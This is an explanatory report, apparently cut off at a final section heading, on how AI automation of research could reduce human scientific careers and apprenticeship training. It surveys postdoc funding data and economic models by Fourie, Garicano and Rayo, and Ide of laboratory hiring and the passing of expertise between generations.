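# Human scientific careers when AI automates research, and the risk of losing research talent for good

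## How scientists are made, and the argument that losing them is hard to undo

Research scientists learn by doing research for someone more experienced, often for the better part of a decade after a first degree. Most of modern science depends on this arrangement because the people still in training also carry out much of the research. AI systems now do a growing share of the same work. Some scientists and AI researchers fear that if universities and funders stop supporting human researchers, able people will go elsewhere, including those who would have taught the next generation. Society would then lack the experts it needs to direct and check AI's research, and they fear that money could not quickly repair the loss. Judging that fear requires knowing how the training works and who pays for it.

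### The career ladder

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, so this section describes the American career path. A PhD student in the biomedical sciences typically spends five or six years on the degree, mostly in the group of a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory, wins its grants and hires its members. The student lives on a stipend from those grants, from a fellowship, or from the university in return for teaching. Many graduates then take a postdoctoral position, or postdoc (a person in the position is also called a postdoc). The two main federal science funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation, define it as a "temporary and defined period of mentored, advanced training". A minority of postdocs go on to a tenure-track post, a faculty job that can become permanent, and start their own laboratories. The university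 typically pays the new leader's salary, and grants pay for much of the rest, including the next set of PhD students and postdocs. This report calls PhD students and postdocs junior researchers.

A postdoc is officially a period of training, but most of the funding pays for labour. *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions* (Ginther and Rosenbloom, 2025) reports that 62 percent of US postdocs in 2023 were paid from research grants and only 14 percent from fellowships or traineeships. A research grant pays for results on the principal investigator's project, and the principal investigator hires people who will produce them. Economists call this an apprenticeship, in which the novice accepts low pay in return for training. According to a study described in *Study recommends changes to postdoctoral science positions* (Diepenbrock, 2017), a biomedical postdoc costs its holder roughly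 three years' salary over the first 15 years of a career.

The number of postdocs at US universities rose from 18,101 in 1979 to a peak of 68,500 in 2019, then fell to 65,850 in 2023, according to Ginther and Rosenbloom. Better counting explains part of the rise, but graduate student numbers only doubled over roughly the same period, and full-time science and engineering faculty grew by 88 percent between 1977 and 2017. The odds of promotion fell accordingly. The share of biomedical PhDs who reached a faculty post within ten years of graduating dropped sharply after 2000, and one study cited by Ginther and Rosenbloom found that only 17 percent of scientists who enter a postdoc ever get a tenure-track job.

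American science already loses most of the postdocs it trains, so a smaller intake would not necessarily mean less expertise. Much depends on who leaves and what they know. The number of postdocs who are US citizens began to fall in 2019, before AI could do much research, and had not recovered by 2023. Ars Technica's *Science PhDs face a challenging and uncertain future* (2025) reports that some universities have more recently reduced or paused PhD admissions because of federal funding cuts, a cause separate from AI.

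### What novices learn beside an expert

*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), an essay from the French computing institute Inria, lists what a supervisor passes on besides information: intuitions, a sense of which questions deserve the effort, and a feel for when to trust a result. This is usually called tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgment that nobody can fully write down and that people learn by working alongside someone who has it.

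Junior scientists develop judgment by doing routine work. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, DeBardeleben (2026) describes a senior scientist asking a junior colleague to run a batch of simulations and interpret the results. By repeatedly dealing with failed runs and imperfect data, the colleague learns to recognize an odd result. DeBardeleben adds that if AI agents take over this work, institutions will have to find some deliberate way to develop the same judgment.

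A country could publish more science while its research capacity declines. Research capacity is the ability of a society's people and institutions to do, judge and direct science, as distinct from the number of results they produce. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes the "paradoxical situation" in which productivity rises while people have fewer opportunities to take part and train. The part of research capacity most at issue is steering, which means choosing research questions, judging results and deciding what to act on when AI systems do much of the work.

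### What AI does in research at the end of 2026

Automation of research has gone furthest in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that had been given about 4,000 open problems. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of results, and an average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by the company's ChatGPT Pro service. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The pace has startled mathematicians. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote in September that leading models had gone in three months from about the level of a strong student to solving open research questions.

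In biomedicine, Google's Co-Scientist uses AI agents to debate and rank hypotheses, such as new uses for existing drugs. Human experts chose which proposals received laboratory time, and researchers tested those at the bench. DeBardeleben, who discusses both systems, distinguishes the two fields by whether the work requires physical contact with the world. A computer can both propose and check mathematical results, but someone still has to prepare a biological specimen. AI can therefore sometimes do a mathematics student's entire job, while for a biology student it does the reading, analysis and drafting.

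### The argument in four claims

Jeannot gives the fullest version. If an AI system can do in hours what takes a PhD student three years, a rational institution may hire fewer students and buy more computing. Output rises at first. Then the supply of trained scientists shrinks, and eventually the ability to understand, evaluate and correct the AI systems withers as well. That chain joins four claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others:

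1. Automation lowers the demand for human researchers, or the support available to them.
2. Able people respond by leaving research or never entering it.
3. The loss is slow to reverse, or impossible.
4. Society needs the lost expertise to steer AI-driven science.

**Falling demand.** AI can start replacing students on small tasks. A professor with a half-formed idea used to give it to a student for a week or a month. An AI system now returns something in minutes, and the student misses a chance to learn how to frame a problem. Student labour has also been the economic basis for the apprenticeship. *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026), an essay from the research institute Data & Society, argues that once research no longer needs that labour, taking on a student becomes an act of mentorship that a professor must choose despite the slower pace.

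The main reply is that cheap AI raises the value of the work it cannot yet do, and so the demand for people to do it. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* compares this to hand-loom weavers, who prospered after machines made yarn cheap, and suggests that experimental biologists may see a similar boom. Power looms ended the weavers' boom in the early 1800s, so the precedent better supports a temporary rise in demand than a lasting one. Physicists, at least, seem to be benefiting so far. Cranmer, a panellist quoted in Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *When AI Can Do It All, What Will Be Left*, saw no job displacement yet and credited AI with bringing new investment into the field.

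Demand for scientists could also fall before AI can replace them, if funders cut support because they expect that it will. In July 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, disputed the belief, which they attributed to many technologists, that the US cuts are perfectly timed because AI could remove the need for a large scientific workforce. Also in 2025, Gross, in *AI holds promise in scientific research, but can't replace humans*, raised the possibility that the federal government was looking to AI to fill the gap left by its cuts. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, notes that the National Science Foundation launched an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics in the fall of 2025 while cutting the budgets of its sister institutes. The timing is suggestive, but none of these accounts identifies an official who cut a grant because of AI, and the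 White House gives "ending waste" as its reason, so for now AI is only a possible motive for the cuts.

**Departure.** People commit to a decade of training on a guess about the job at the end of it, so a forecast alone can put them off. Two days after OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its models had solved one of mathematics' most famous problems, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up, told students and staff at Berkeley that they might be entering "a profession that might not even exist". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that they were angry. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) discusses a survey in which about 70 percent of the 268 early-career mathematicians thought they had become less likely to stay. Many mathematicians, however, expect AI to complement human talent for some time. A reporter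 found this mood in more than 20 interviews for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

A loss of scientists could outlast its temporary cause, an effect called hysteresis. Training time alone would cause some of this, since a student who starts today will not lead a laboratory for about a decade. A gap in the succession of teachers would cause far more, and Romero argues that those who give up now will be unable to help later generations. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, sees some chance of a world in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost", though The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* adds that he thinks so extreme an outcome unlikely. Jorg Grandl, a neurobiologist at Duke University, told The Transmitter that universities can partly make up for a shortage of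 money, but that the loss of a generation "cannot be easily reversed". The claim, if true, applies whatever made people leave, although Grandl was speaking of funding cuts.

The counterargument is that societies have rebuilt support for science before and can do so again. *Math after AI* (2026) describes how scientists have been supported in the past, from royal patronage to Newton's post at the Royal Mint. Ginther and Rosenbloom examine a more recent case, the doubling of the NIH budget between 1998 and 2004. Foreign researchers filled the new postdoc positions first, and the annual number of US life-science doctorates then rose from about 8,500 in 2004 to about 12,000 in 2012. More funding does attract people, with a lag of several years. But those students joined existing laboratories and learned from scientists who had never left, so the case offers little evidence about recovery once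 the teachers are gone.

**The need for experts.** *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) presents Auto-Psych, a system that proposes and tests theories of human cognition. It also warns that automation removes training opportunities and may leave fewer people qualified to judge what such systems produce. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that people who lack tacit knowledge can only treat the system as an oracle when faced with a surprising result. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a science in which humans direct AI delegates, but concedes that this presupposes a supply of experts and asks where they will come from. Chu (2026), in *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, shares the premise but hopefully concludes that society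 will prize people who can still correct the machines.

DeBardeleben considers the objection that judging is also reasoning, so AI will get better at that too. He answers that computation cannot supply measurements nobody has made or the authority of an institution that must answer for its decisions. This supports keeping somebody accountable, but it does not show that this person needs ten years at the bench, or that society needs tens of thousands of them. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, accepts that fewer economists may carry their discipline's ideas in their heads. He finds the prospect disturbing but still expects enormous benefits to the science. Much of this dispute depends on whether AI will need expert correction for longer than today's experts will keep working. They can supply it for a few more years, but if AI needs it for thirty, people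 who have not yet started a PhD will have to provide it.

### Where the people go

"Leaving science" covers several different moves. A researcher who goes to industry, as Ono did, keeps the skill and often keeps using it, but universities lose a teacher, and outsiders may no longer have access to the work. A researcher who goes abroad is lost to one country but still works as a scientist in another. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts*, describes a marine scientist who took a research programme on seafood and climate change to Helsinki, and notes that nobody can say how many such moves there have been nationally. Leaving academia and leaving the country are separate decisions, so Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, asked young biomedical scientists both about staying in academia and about staying in the United States.

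The world's research capacity falls only when people leave research altogether. The harm takes two forms. A scientist who stops practising loses skill, which is called deskilling. A student who never starts, or who finishes a PhD in which AI did the formative work, never develops the skill, and employment records will not show the gap.

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, and each kind has a typical weakness. In all the recent American records, a drop in hiring or enrolment after early 2025 could come from either AI or lower federal funding, because funding fell in the same years that AI improved.

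| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automation lowers demand or support | Economic models of laboratory hiring; records of posts and admissions | Models assume how far AI can replace people |
| Able people leave or never enter | Career records; surveys of intentions | Intentions are not moves, and records lag |
| The loss is hard to reverse | Laboratories and countries that lost funding or colleagues; historical cases of lost expertise; models of how skill passes between generations | The losses had causes other than AI |
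| Steering needs the lost expertise | Experiments on learning with AI; tests of AI research systems with and without expert help | Results date quickly as AI improves |

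## Economic models of how many people a laboratory will employ

AI could increase or reduce the number of people a laboratory employs. Each experiment needs fewer people, but the lower cost of research may lead the laboratory to run more experiments. If AI takes over half the tasks in each experiment, a laboratory that runs the same number of experiments needs half its staff, while one that runs three times as many needs 50% more staff than before.

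If the amount of work stays the same, AI that makes people faster always reduces the number of jobs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models a team that chooses its size to finish a fixed project as soon as possible, given that a larger team spends more time coordinating. The best size falls from 100 people without AI to 18 with agents that make each person ten times as fast. But scientists rarely run out of things to study, so a model of a laboratory has to let the amount of work grow.

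### Fourie's model, step by step

*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026), a working paper from Stellenbosch University, is the most explicit attempt to model laboratory employment. In publication data, AI use is associated with larger teams, yet a single mathematician with AI can now do work that used to need collaborators. The paper tries to reconcile these two observations.

The laboratory has a leader with judgment C, which covers setting the direction and evaluating results. Everything else, such as running experiments, writing code and collecting data, counts as execution, X. The two combine as follows:

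output = C^(1−b) × X^b

The number b, between 0 and 1, is the weight of execution in output. The supply of judgment is fixed, so extra execution brings diminishing returns. With b = 0.6, doubling execution raises output by about 52 percent.

Execution consists of many tasks. Some are irreducibly human, for instance because somebody has to handle a specimen. The rest are codifiable, meaning that someone can specify them well enough for software to do them, and AI takes on more of these as it improves. The automated share, s, is the fraction of all tasks that AI does in practice. If a person costs 1 per unit of work and AI costs r, the average cost of a unit of execution is

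c = 1 − (1 − r)s

The laboratory buys execution until another unit costs more than it is worth, which gives X = C × (b/c)^(1/(1−b)). People do the remaining fraction of each unit, so the number employed besides the leader is

m = X × (1 − s)

As s rises, X grows and (1 − s) shrinks. Fourie proves that employment can turn at most once, from growth to decline. Displacement wins in the end because the unit cost can never fall below r, the price of AI, while the share of work left for people can fall all the way to zero. The turning point is at

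s* = (b − r) / (b(1 − r))

If AI costs too much relative to its usefulness (r at or above b), the team shrinks from the start.

With b = 0.6, r = 0.10 and no irreducibly human tasks, the peak is at s = 0.5/0.54 ≈ 0.926. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its level before automation. The last column gives the solution to the same equations for a laboratory with a fixed budget, a case Fourie does not consider.

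| Automated share | Execution carried out | Spending on execution | People employed | People employed on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.91 |
| 0.926 | 88 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 255 | 28 | 2.5 | 0.09 |

Without a budget limit, employment is still 2.5 times its starting level when AI does 99 percent of the tasks. It drops below the starting level only at about 99.7 percent, then falls towards zero, until the leader is the only person left in the laboratory.

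The outcome changes if even a small share of tasks always needs a person. If that share is 1 percent, s cannot exceed 0.99, and the team settles at 2.5 times its original size. At 5 percent, it settles at 6.2 times, slightly below the peak. Above 7.4 percent, which is 1 − s*, there is no peak, and the team grows to its long-run size. On these numbers, teams would shrink only in fields with almost nothing left for people to do.

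### Who pays for the boom

That conclusion depends heavily on Fourie's assumption that the laboratory can always pay for execution that is worth its cost. At the peak, the laboratory in the model spends almost 15 times what it did before. A firm selling a product might do that, but a university laboratory can spend only what its grants allow.

On a fixed budget, the laboratory loses people from the first automated task onward. At s = 0.926, it does six times as much execution with 44 percent of the staff, so output rises while training opportunities disappear. The funder would have to multiply the budget by 2.25 to keep everyone employed. For grant-funded science, the first claim in the argument therefore depends largely on whether governments respond to cheaper research by funding much more of it or by keeping the savings.

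The size of the boom is also extremely sensitive to b, which nobody has measured well for laboratories. Fourie lets b range from 0.4 to 0.8. With r at 0.10, the peak is 1.7 times the original staff when b is 0.4 and about 910 times when b is 0.8. The second figure is absurd, and it would be unwise to take the 6.5 in the example as a forecast.

Falling AI prices complicate the model's predictions. If AI's relative cost falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the peak moves to s = 0.993, where the laboratory would employ 188 times its original staff and spend 465 times as much. Its budget would run out long before that point. Fourie shows that cheaper AI eventually removes the peak for any field with some irreducibly human work, and that a sharp enough price fall can create additional turning points, so "at most one peak" holds only while prices stay fixed. The model also assumes fixed wages, but if every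 laboratory tried to hire several times as many people, their pay would rise and hiring would slow.

The model also holds the leader's judgment, C, fixed. Employment is proportional to C, so halving C halves the team at every level of automation. Fourie acknowledges that automation could reduce the supply of future leaders if people learn judgment by doing execution. Models of learning from experts address that possibility directly, but in this model leaders never need replacing and junior researchers cannot become leaders. If AI let many junior researchers run one-person laboratories, teams could disappear without any fall in the number of scientists.

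Leaders may also run short of attention well before they run short of money. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) reports that AI tools produced material faster than the group could evaluate it. One participant called AI "a multiplier for personal work, not team work". A single sprint under deadline pressure is weak evidence, and the paper presents the pattern only as a hypothesis. But if the pattern is common, extra execution adds less to output than a high b implies, and the hiring boom would be smaller. Alternatively, laboratories might hire people to check the material.

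In structural biology, AI has already taken over a central task. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence, which researchers used to work out slowly at the bench. Cavalli, in *Responding to Advances in AI*, studied academic laboratories that had competed on the same problem. After AlphaFold's success in 2018, generalist principal investigators shrank their groups, while specialists expanded theirs and hired more computer scientists. Both of the model's effects appeared at once, in different laboratories. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that scientists still determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate, because they use the predictions to help with the experiments. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins whose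 structure was already known. In this field, at least, easier prediction created more work, although much of that work is physical and AI cannot yet take it over.

### When teams might peak, and where

To put dates on the peak, Fourie uses a measure of AI progress on software tasks to estimate how quickly AI is covering research tasks. METR, a group that tests AI capabilities, reports a "time horizon", which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Fourie assumes that AI covers half of codifiable research tasks when the horizon equals the length of the median one, and that coverage then rises along a curve towards 100 percent. The length of that median task is a guess, between 2 and 24 hours.

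If laboratories adopt each new capability at once, 20,000 simulations over the uncertain inputs give a median peak of 2027.2 for a team with no irreducibly human tasks. The 90 percent interval runs from 2026.4 to 2028.1. Adding an adoption lag of six months to two years moves the median to 2028.5 and the interval to 2027.4 to 2029.6.

Both dates assume that adoption eventually reaches 100 percent of codifiable tasks. If it stops between 80 and 100 percent, the chance that employment peaks at all drops to about half. The chance is 42 percent if adoption stops at 90 percent, and 11 percent if it stops at 80 percent. Scientists who insist on doing a tenth of these tasks themselves could thus prevent the decline, provided that someone pays for the extra research.

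The model also predicts that fields with less irreducibly human work should peak first. Fourie scored 3,600 abstracts from thirty fields by how much physical work the research involved, and seven fields fell below the 7.4 percent threshold: algebra and number theory; geometry and topology; statistics and probability; computer science theory; computer science applications; statistical and nonlinear physics; and political science.

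Theoretical computer science and the combined field of algebra and number theory were the only fields to score zero for physical work, so the forecast that gives a date applies only to them. Organic chemistry scored above 0.9. But physical work is only a rough stand-in for work that needs a person. A political scientist who has to win an interview subject's trust, for example, may be harder to replace than the score suggests.

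The software benchmark is the least reliable input to the dates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, and that a computer can score the results, whereas most real work is messier. It also says that horizons across all economically valuable tasks would probably differ by several orders of magnitude. Even when a model succeeds at a task half the time, people still have to work on that task because someone must find the failures.

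The peak also lies well beyond what the benchmark can reliably measure. In the worked example, where the median research task takes seven hours, the peak occurs at a horizon of about 87 hours. Fourie projects that horizon by extending a trend in which it doubles about every four months, but METR cautioned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that progress was fast but becoming harder to measure. The benchmark may understate progress in mathematics, where AI has solved many open problems since the summer.

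### No effect on team size so far

In the early stages of automation, the model implies that teams should grow faster where the work is less physical. Fourie tested this on 2,279 principal investigators and their 36,186 preprints (papers posted before journal publication). Through December 2025, teams grew slightly more in physical work, the opposite of the prediction, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero (0.19, standard error 0.26). Provisional data to June 2026 were also inconclusive. A simple comparison between fields gave a statistically significant result, also in the wrong direction, but it disappeared once Fourie accounted for a two-decade trend of teams growing faster in physical fields.

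Fourie's explanation is that AI had barely arrived. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March and found that 81 percent had tried chatbots for research, but only 20 percent had adopted agents that write and run analysis code by themselves. Use of these agents surged only from late December 2025, and teams form long before their papers appear. This defence is reasonable, but it means the data do not yet support either the predicted growth or the predicted decline. Authors per paper is also an imperfect measure of employment, because a laboratory can hire people and put them on separate projects. Fourie plans a proper test in the first half of 2030, using records to the end of 2029.

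### Which scientists gain

Fourie treats all team members as interchangeable. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, instead divide scientists into those who know how to use AI in their field and "ordinary" scientists who do not. As AI becomes useful for more tasks, the AI experts take over work that ordinary scientists used to do. The experts' wages rise relative to those of ordinary scientists, and higher productivity only partly compensates those displaced. Training more scientists to use AI narrows the gap and also increases total output, because the expertise becomes cheap enough to apply to more tasks. The early advantage may be concentrated at top universities, where researchers were 40 percent more likely than others to use coding agents in Anthropic's survey.

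In a second version, everyone has AI but scientists differ in their other skills. AI "opens" a task when it lets people with general training do it, as may be happening with data analysis in the social sciences. It "closes" a task when it helps only those with rare expertise, which Agrawal and colleagues think likely in theoretical physics. Newcomers benefit from an opened task, but they would also earn less from spending years mastering it. If scientists crowd into the opened tasks, the tasks left with too few people hold back the whole process.

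These models assume that human judgment will remain indispensable for roughly the next ten years. They describe how the gains would be divided in that case, but cannot show that the assumption is correct. Agrawal and colleagues also cite Cavalli as evidence that specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check AlphaFold's predictions, but Cavalli's own summary reports that they hired more computer scientists. This difference matters to a biology student deciding whether to specialise.

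Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, models research assistants who accept poor terms in the hope of a PhD place. In the model, AI replaces some of their tasks and makes them better at others. But admission depends on rank among the applicants, and the number of places does not grow when AI improves everyone's work.

### Why the speed matters

Grigsby and Zorzi (2026), in *The Labor Market Consequences of Rapid Sectoral Shifts*, model what happens to workers when one sector shrinks and another grows, and apply the model to the move away from fossil fuels. They find that ending the transition in 2050 instead of 2060 reduces the average loss of earnings and increases the number of workers who gain, but makes the worst losses a fifth larger. No one has fitted the model to scientists, who may not have an equally suitable sector to move into.

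Fourie's own assumptions imply a far faster shift than that. If the horizon doubled every four months and adoption were immediate, the laboratory in the worked example would go from half automated to peak employment in about 15 months. Over the next year, employment would fall from 6.5 to 2.5 times its starting level. A student recruited during the boom would still be working on the PhD when the boom ended, and universities could not train enough people in time to fill the jobs. Slow adoption would lengthen this timeline, but today's vacancies would probably still be a poor guide to the job market at the end of a degree.

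Income losses may still be modest. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, followed Swedish workers whose occupations shrank and found that average earnings from 1986 to 2013 were no more than 2 to 5 percent lower as a result. But research capacity can fall even when scientists' incomes barely change, because some may move smoothly into well-paid jobs outside research.

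## Economic models of how expertise passes from one generation to the next

Laboratory leaders acquire their judgment as junior researchers, so hiring decisions made today also affect who will be able to lead a laboratory in twenty years. Fourie's model leaves out this learning. Economists have studied who pays for this kind of learning since the 1960s, and several have recently added AI to their models.

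### Becker's training problem

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that employers have little reason to pay for training in general skills, which are just as useful to other employers, because a rival can hire the worker at a higher wage once the training is over. According to the summary in Garicano and Rayo's *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013), people still get trained because they have good reason to pay for it themselves, for example by working for less than their work is worth. Research skills are very general, since a postdoc who has learned to design experiments in one laboratory can design them in another.

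Most trainees have little cash to pay for their training, and loans are hard to get. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, explains that lenders are reluctant because nobody can easily verify that tacit knowledge has been passed on, and a bank cannot repossess it. Trainees therefore have to offer their labour in exchange. In a PhD, that work is also most of what the student gets in return. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the degree's lasting value is the practice in discovery that comes from the dissertation, since AI models can increasingly supply the content of coursework.

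AI threatens this bargain by doing the work that trainees used to exchange for training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, economist Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics gives the example of a law firm. The firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covered the associate's salary and made the training worthwhile. If software reviews the contracts in minutes, that revenue disappears, while rivals can still hire the associate away after five years. Every firm would then do better to let others train the lawyers.

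### Garicano and Rayo: what a trainee can still offer

In 2013, Garicano and Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University, modelled such a bargain without AI. The expert can teach at any speed, and the novice starts with no money or knowledge and can leave at any time. If the expert taught everything on the first day, the novice would leave at once and the expert would get nothing. The expert therefore teaches in instalments, and the novice hands over all output until the training ends.

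The length of the training follows from the novice's temptation to leave. Let F be the yearly output of a fully trained person, r the interest rate and T the length of the training in years. A novice who leaves at time t goes on producing at the level reached so far, while one who stays will produce F from time T onward. The expert teaches just enough to make the two options equally attractive, which gives

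novice's output at time t = F × e^(−r(T − t))

The expert keeps this output throughout the training. Its value at the start is

expert's return = F × T × e^(−rT)

A longer training period brings more years of payment, but each year's payment is smaller because the expert has to hold back more knowledge. The expert's return is highest at T = 1/r, or ten years if the interest rate is 10 percent. With T = 1/r in the first equation, the novice's output starts at F/e, about 37 percent of the full level, whatever the interest rate. Garicano and Rayo (2017) call this the "1/e rule" in the published version of the paper. Euler's number, e ≈ 2.718, appears in their later work on AI because of this rule.

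In that later paper, *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025), AI can do the work of anyone below a certain level of skill. Nobody will pay for a novice below that level, so the expert has to give away at least enough knowledge to lift the novice above it. The effect of AI on the bargain depends on what the paper calls the expertise leverage ratio:

L = output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

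If L is above e, AI's level lies below F/e. The expert would have started the novice above that level even without AI, so AI does not worsen the bargain and may make the graduate more productive. If L is below e, the expert has to give away more than before and has less left to sell. In that case, the 2013 equations give a training period of ln(L)/r and a return of A × ln(L)/r, where A is the output of a novice who can just outperform AI.

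The table uses these formulas with a 10 percent interest rate. The output figures are illustrative and scaled so that a graduate's annual output before AI is 100.

| Case | A | F | L | Novice's starting output | Years of training | Expert's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | 100 | – | 37 | 10 | 368 |
| AI mostly helps graduates | 40 | 160 | 4 | 59 | 10 | 589 |
| AI mostly replaces novices | 80 | 120 | 1.5 | 80 | 4.1 | 324 |
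| AI nearly matches graduates | 110 | 120 | 1.09 | 110 | 0.9 | 96 |

When L is 4, training lasts as long as before and the expert earns 60 percent more from it. When L is 1.5, training lasts about four years and the expert earns 12 percent less. In Kim's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between a rising floor, which is what AI can do alone, and a rising ceiling, which is what a trained person can do with AI's help. When L is below e, training is no longer guaranteed to pay as well as before, but the apprenticeship can still survive. If A is 80 and F is 160, L is 2 and the expert still earns 555.

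In the 2013 model, society would do best if the expert taught everything immediately, but the expert prolongs the training to get more labour from the novice. Cutting the training from ten years to four therefore benefits everyone except the expert, as long as the expert still agrees to teach. The formulas leave out the cost of teaching, which could lead the expert to refuse. If taking on a novice costs the expert 200 in time and materials, the expert would still offer the apprenticeship in the first three rows of the table but not in the fourth. Rayo warns that if this happened across the economy, "we start losing knowledge".

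### Does a laboratory work like this?

*Working to Learn*, a model of apprenticeship by Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo, gives PhD students as an example of trainees who receive a stipend and a lot of teaching in their first years and later have to work as research and teaching assistants. Fudenberg and Rayo's *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (2017) finds that, in their model, the best contract for the employer has apprentices work inefficiently hard for low or no wages, conditions that would be familiar to many postdocs.

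A law firm sells its associates' hours, whereas a principal investigator benefits from students' work through papers, which help to win the next grant. The funder pays the students' stipends, which reduces Becker's problem because a public funder does not mind if a trained scientist moves to a rival laboratory. Similarly, US taxpayers subsidise hospitals' training costs through Medicare because society benefits from competent doctors, according to Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model*.

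Even so, most of this public money reaches junior researchers through grants that pay for results. A principal investigator who can spend a grant on either a student or computing faces a similar choice to the law firm. If the student would take three years to become more useful than an AI system, a four-year grant that has to produce papers is a poor way to pay for the training. Fellowships are less exposed because they fund the person rather than the project. On this reasoning, AI should reduce grant-funded posts before fellowships, but few US postdocs hold one.

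Trainees can also leave more easily in the model than they can in science. A lawyer with half the usual training can still find legal work, but a student who leaves halfway through a PhD has little chance of running a laboratory. Because students need the degree, supervisors have a hold over them that the expert in the model lacks, so they have less reason to ration what they teach.

A more serious problem is that the table holds AI's level fixed for the whole training period. A mathematics student who in the first year can do useful work that AI cannot may lose that advantage by the third. In experimental biology, AI's level is lower because it cannot handle the specimens, and students' bench work can still cover the cost of their training. The ratio therefore probably differs widely between fields, but nobody has yet measured it in any.

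### Ide: the same number of juniors, with worse teachers

Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School, shows that expertise can suffer even if every junior keeps a job. In Ide's model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert runs a project with a fixed set of routine tasks. Machines do some, and several novices do the rest. Each novice acquires exactly the expert's level of skill by working beside the expert, and passes it on in the next period.

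Novices all want to work with the best experts because doing so will raise their own earnings later. They compete by accepting lower wages, but wages cannot fall below zero and novices have no other way to pay, so the best experts have more applicants than places. The least skilled experts cannot afford novices, and their skills are lost when they die. Knowledge grows from one generation to the next because only the better experts pass on their skills.

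Suppose each expert's project needs five novices. If the two generations are the same size, the top fifth of experts train everybody in the next one. AI then takes over one novice's share of the tasks, so each expert needs only four. The novices who lose their places with leading experts go to experts who could not previously attract anyone, and the top quarter now train the next generation. Total junior employment has not changed, but the average teacher is worse.

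When machines replace novices, the harm from lost training appears slowly. If the share of experts above a given skill level falls by a factor of eight each time that level doubles, skills rise by 71 percent per generation when each expert trains five novices and by 59 percent when each trains four. Automation also raises output immediately, partly because more experts can run projects. If the machine is 25 percent more productive than the novice it replaces, total output jumps by 45 percent, leaving aside the cost of the machines. Slower skill growth cancels that gain only after five generations. In science, that would take at least half a century, since a new PhD student takes about a decade to begin training others.

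Ide shows that adopting the technology can still reduce welfare, measured as the discounted income of present and future generations. The market does not prevent this because the novices who lose most cannot pay leading experts to keep them on. They can offer only their labour, which AI has made less valuable.

AI could instead speed up the spread of knowledge, through what Ide calls a scale effect. If automation reduces the time needed to supervise each project, a leading expert can run more of them. In the example, an expert who runs 1.25 projects with four novices each trains five people, the same number as before AI. At 1.5 projects, the expert trains six, and knowledge spreads faster than it did before AI. The hiring boom that Fourie predicts would have this effect if it took place in the best laboratories.

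Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, mainly because payroll records show weaker employment for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Current tools may save experts too little time, or experts may be unable to pay attention to more people. But the payroll records do not show who trains whom, and Ide can cite only anecdotes of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that previously struggled to attract them.

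The central mechanism fits science rather well. Leading laboratories have far more applicants than places, and a student cannot normally get in by offering to work without a stipend. Outside science, Ide describes a study of a large American company which found that younger software engineers received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat near more experienced colleagues.

Scientists usually have more than one teacher, including collaborators and other lab members. Someone who did a PhD in a weak group can also do a postdoc in a strong one. This gives scientists a chance to recover from a poor start, unlike the novices in Ide's model. Students also surpass their supervisors. In extensions to the model, Ide relaxes the assumption of exact copying and allows people to acquire skills by innovating on their own.

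In another respect, Ide's model is too optimistic about science. It assumes that displaced novices always find another expert, but the number of research places depends on budgets. If a leading laboratory turns a student away, a weaker one may not have the money to take them either, and the student may leave research. Where places remain, counts of PhD students might not reveal that more of them were training with less capable scientists. Detecting this would require records that link junior researchers to their supervisors.

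### Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar: how shared knowledge could collapse

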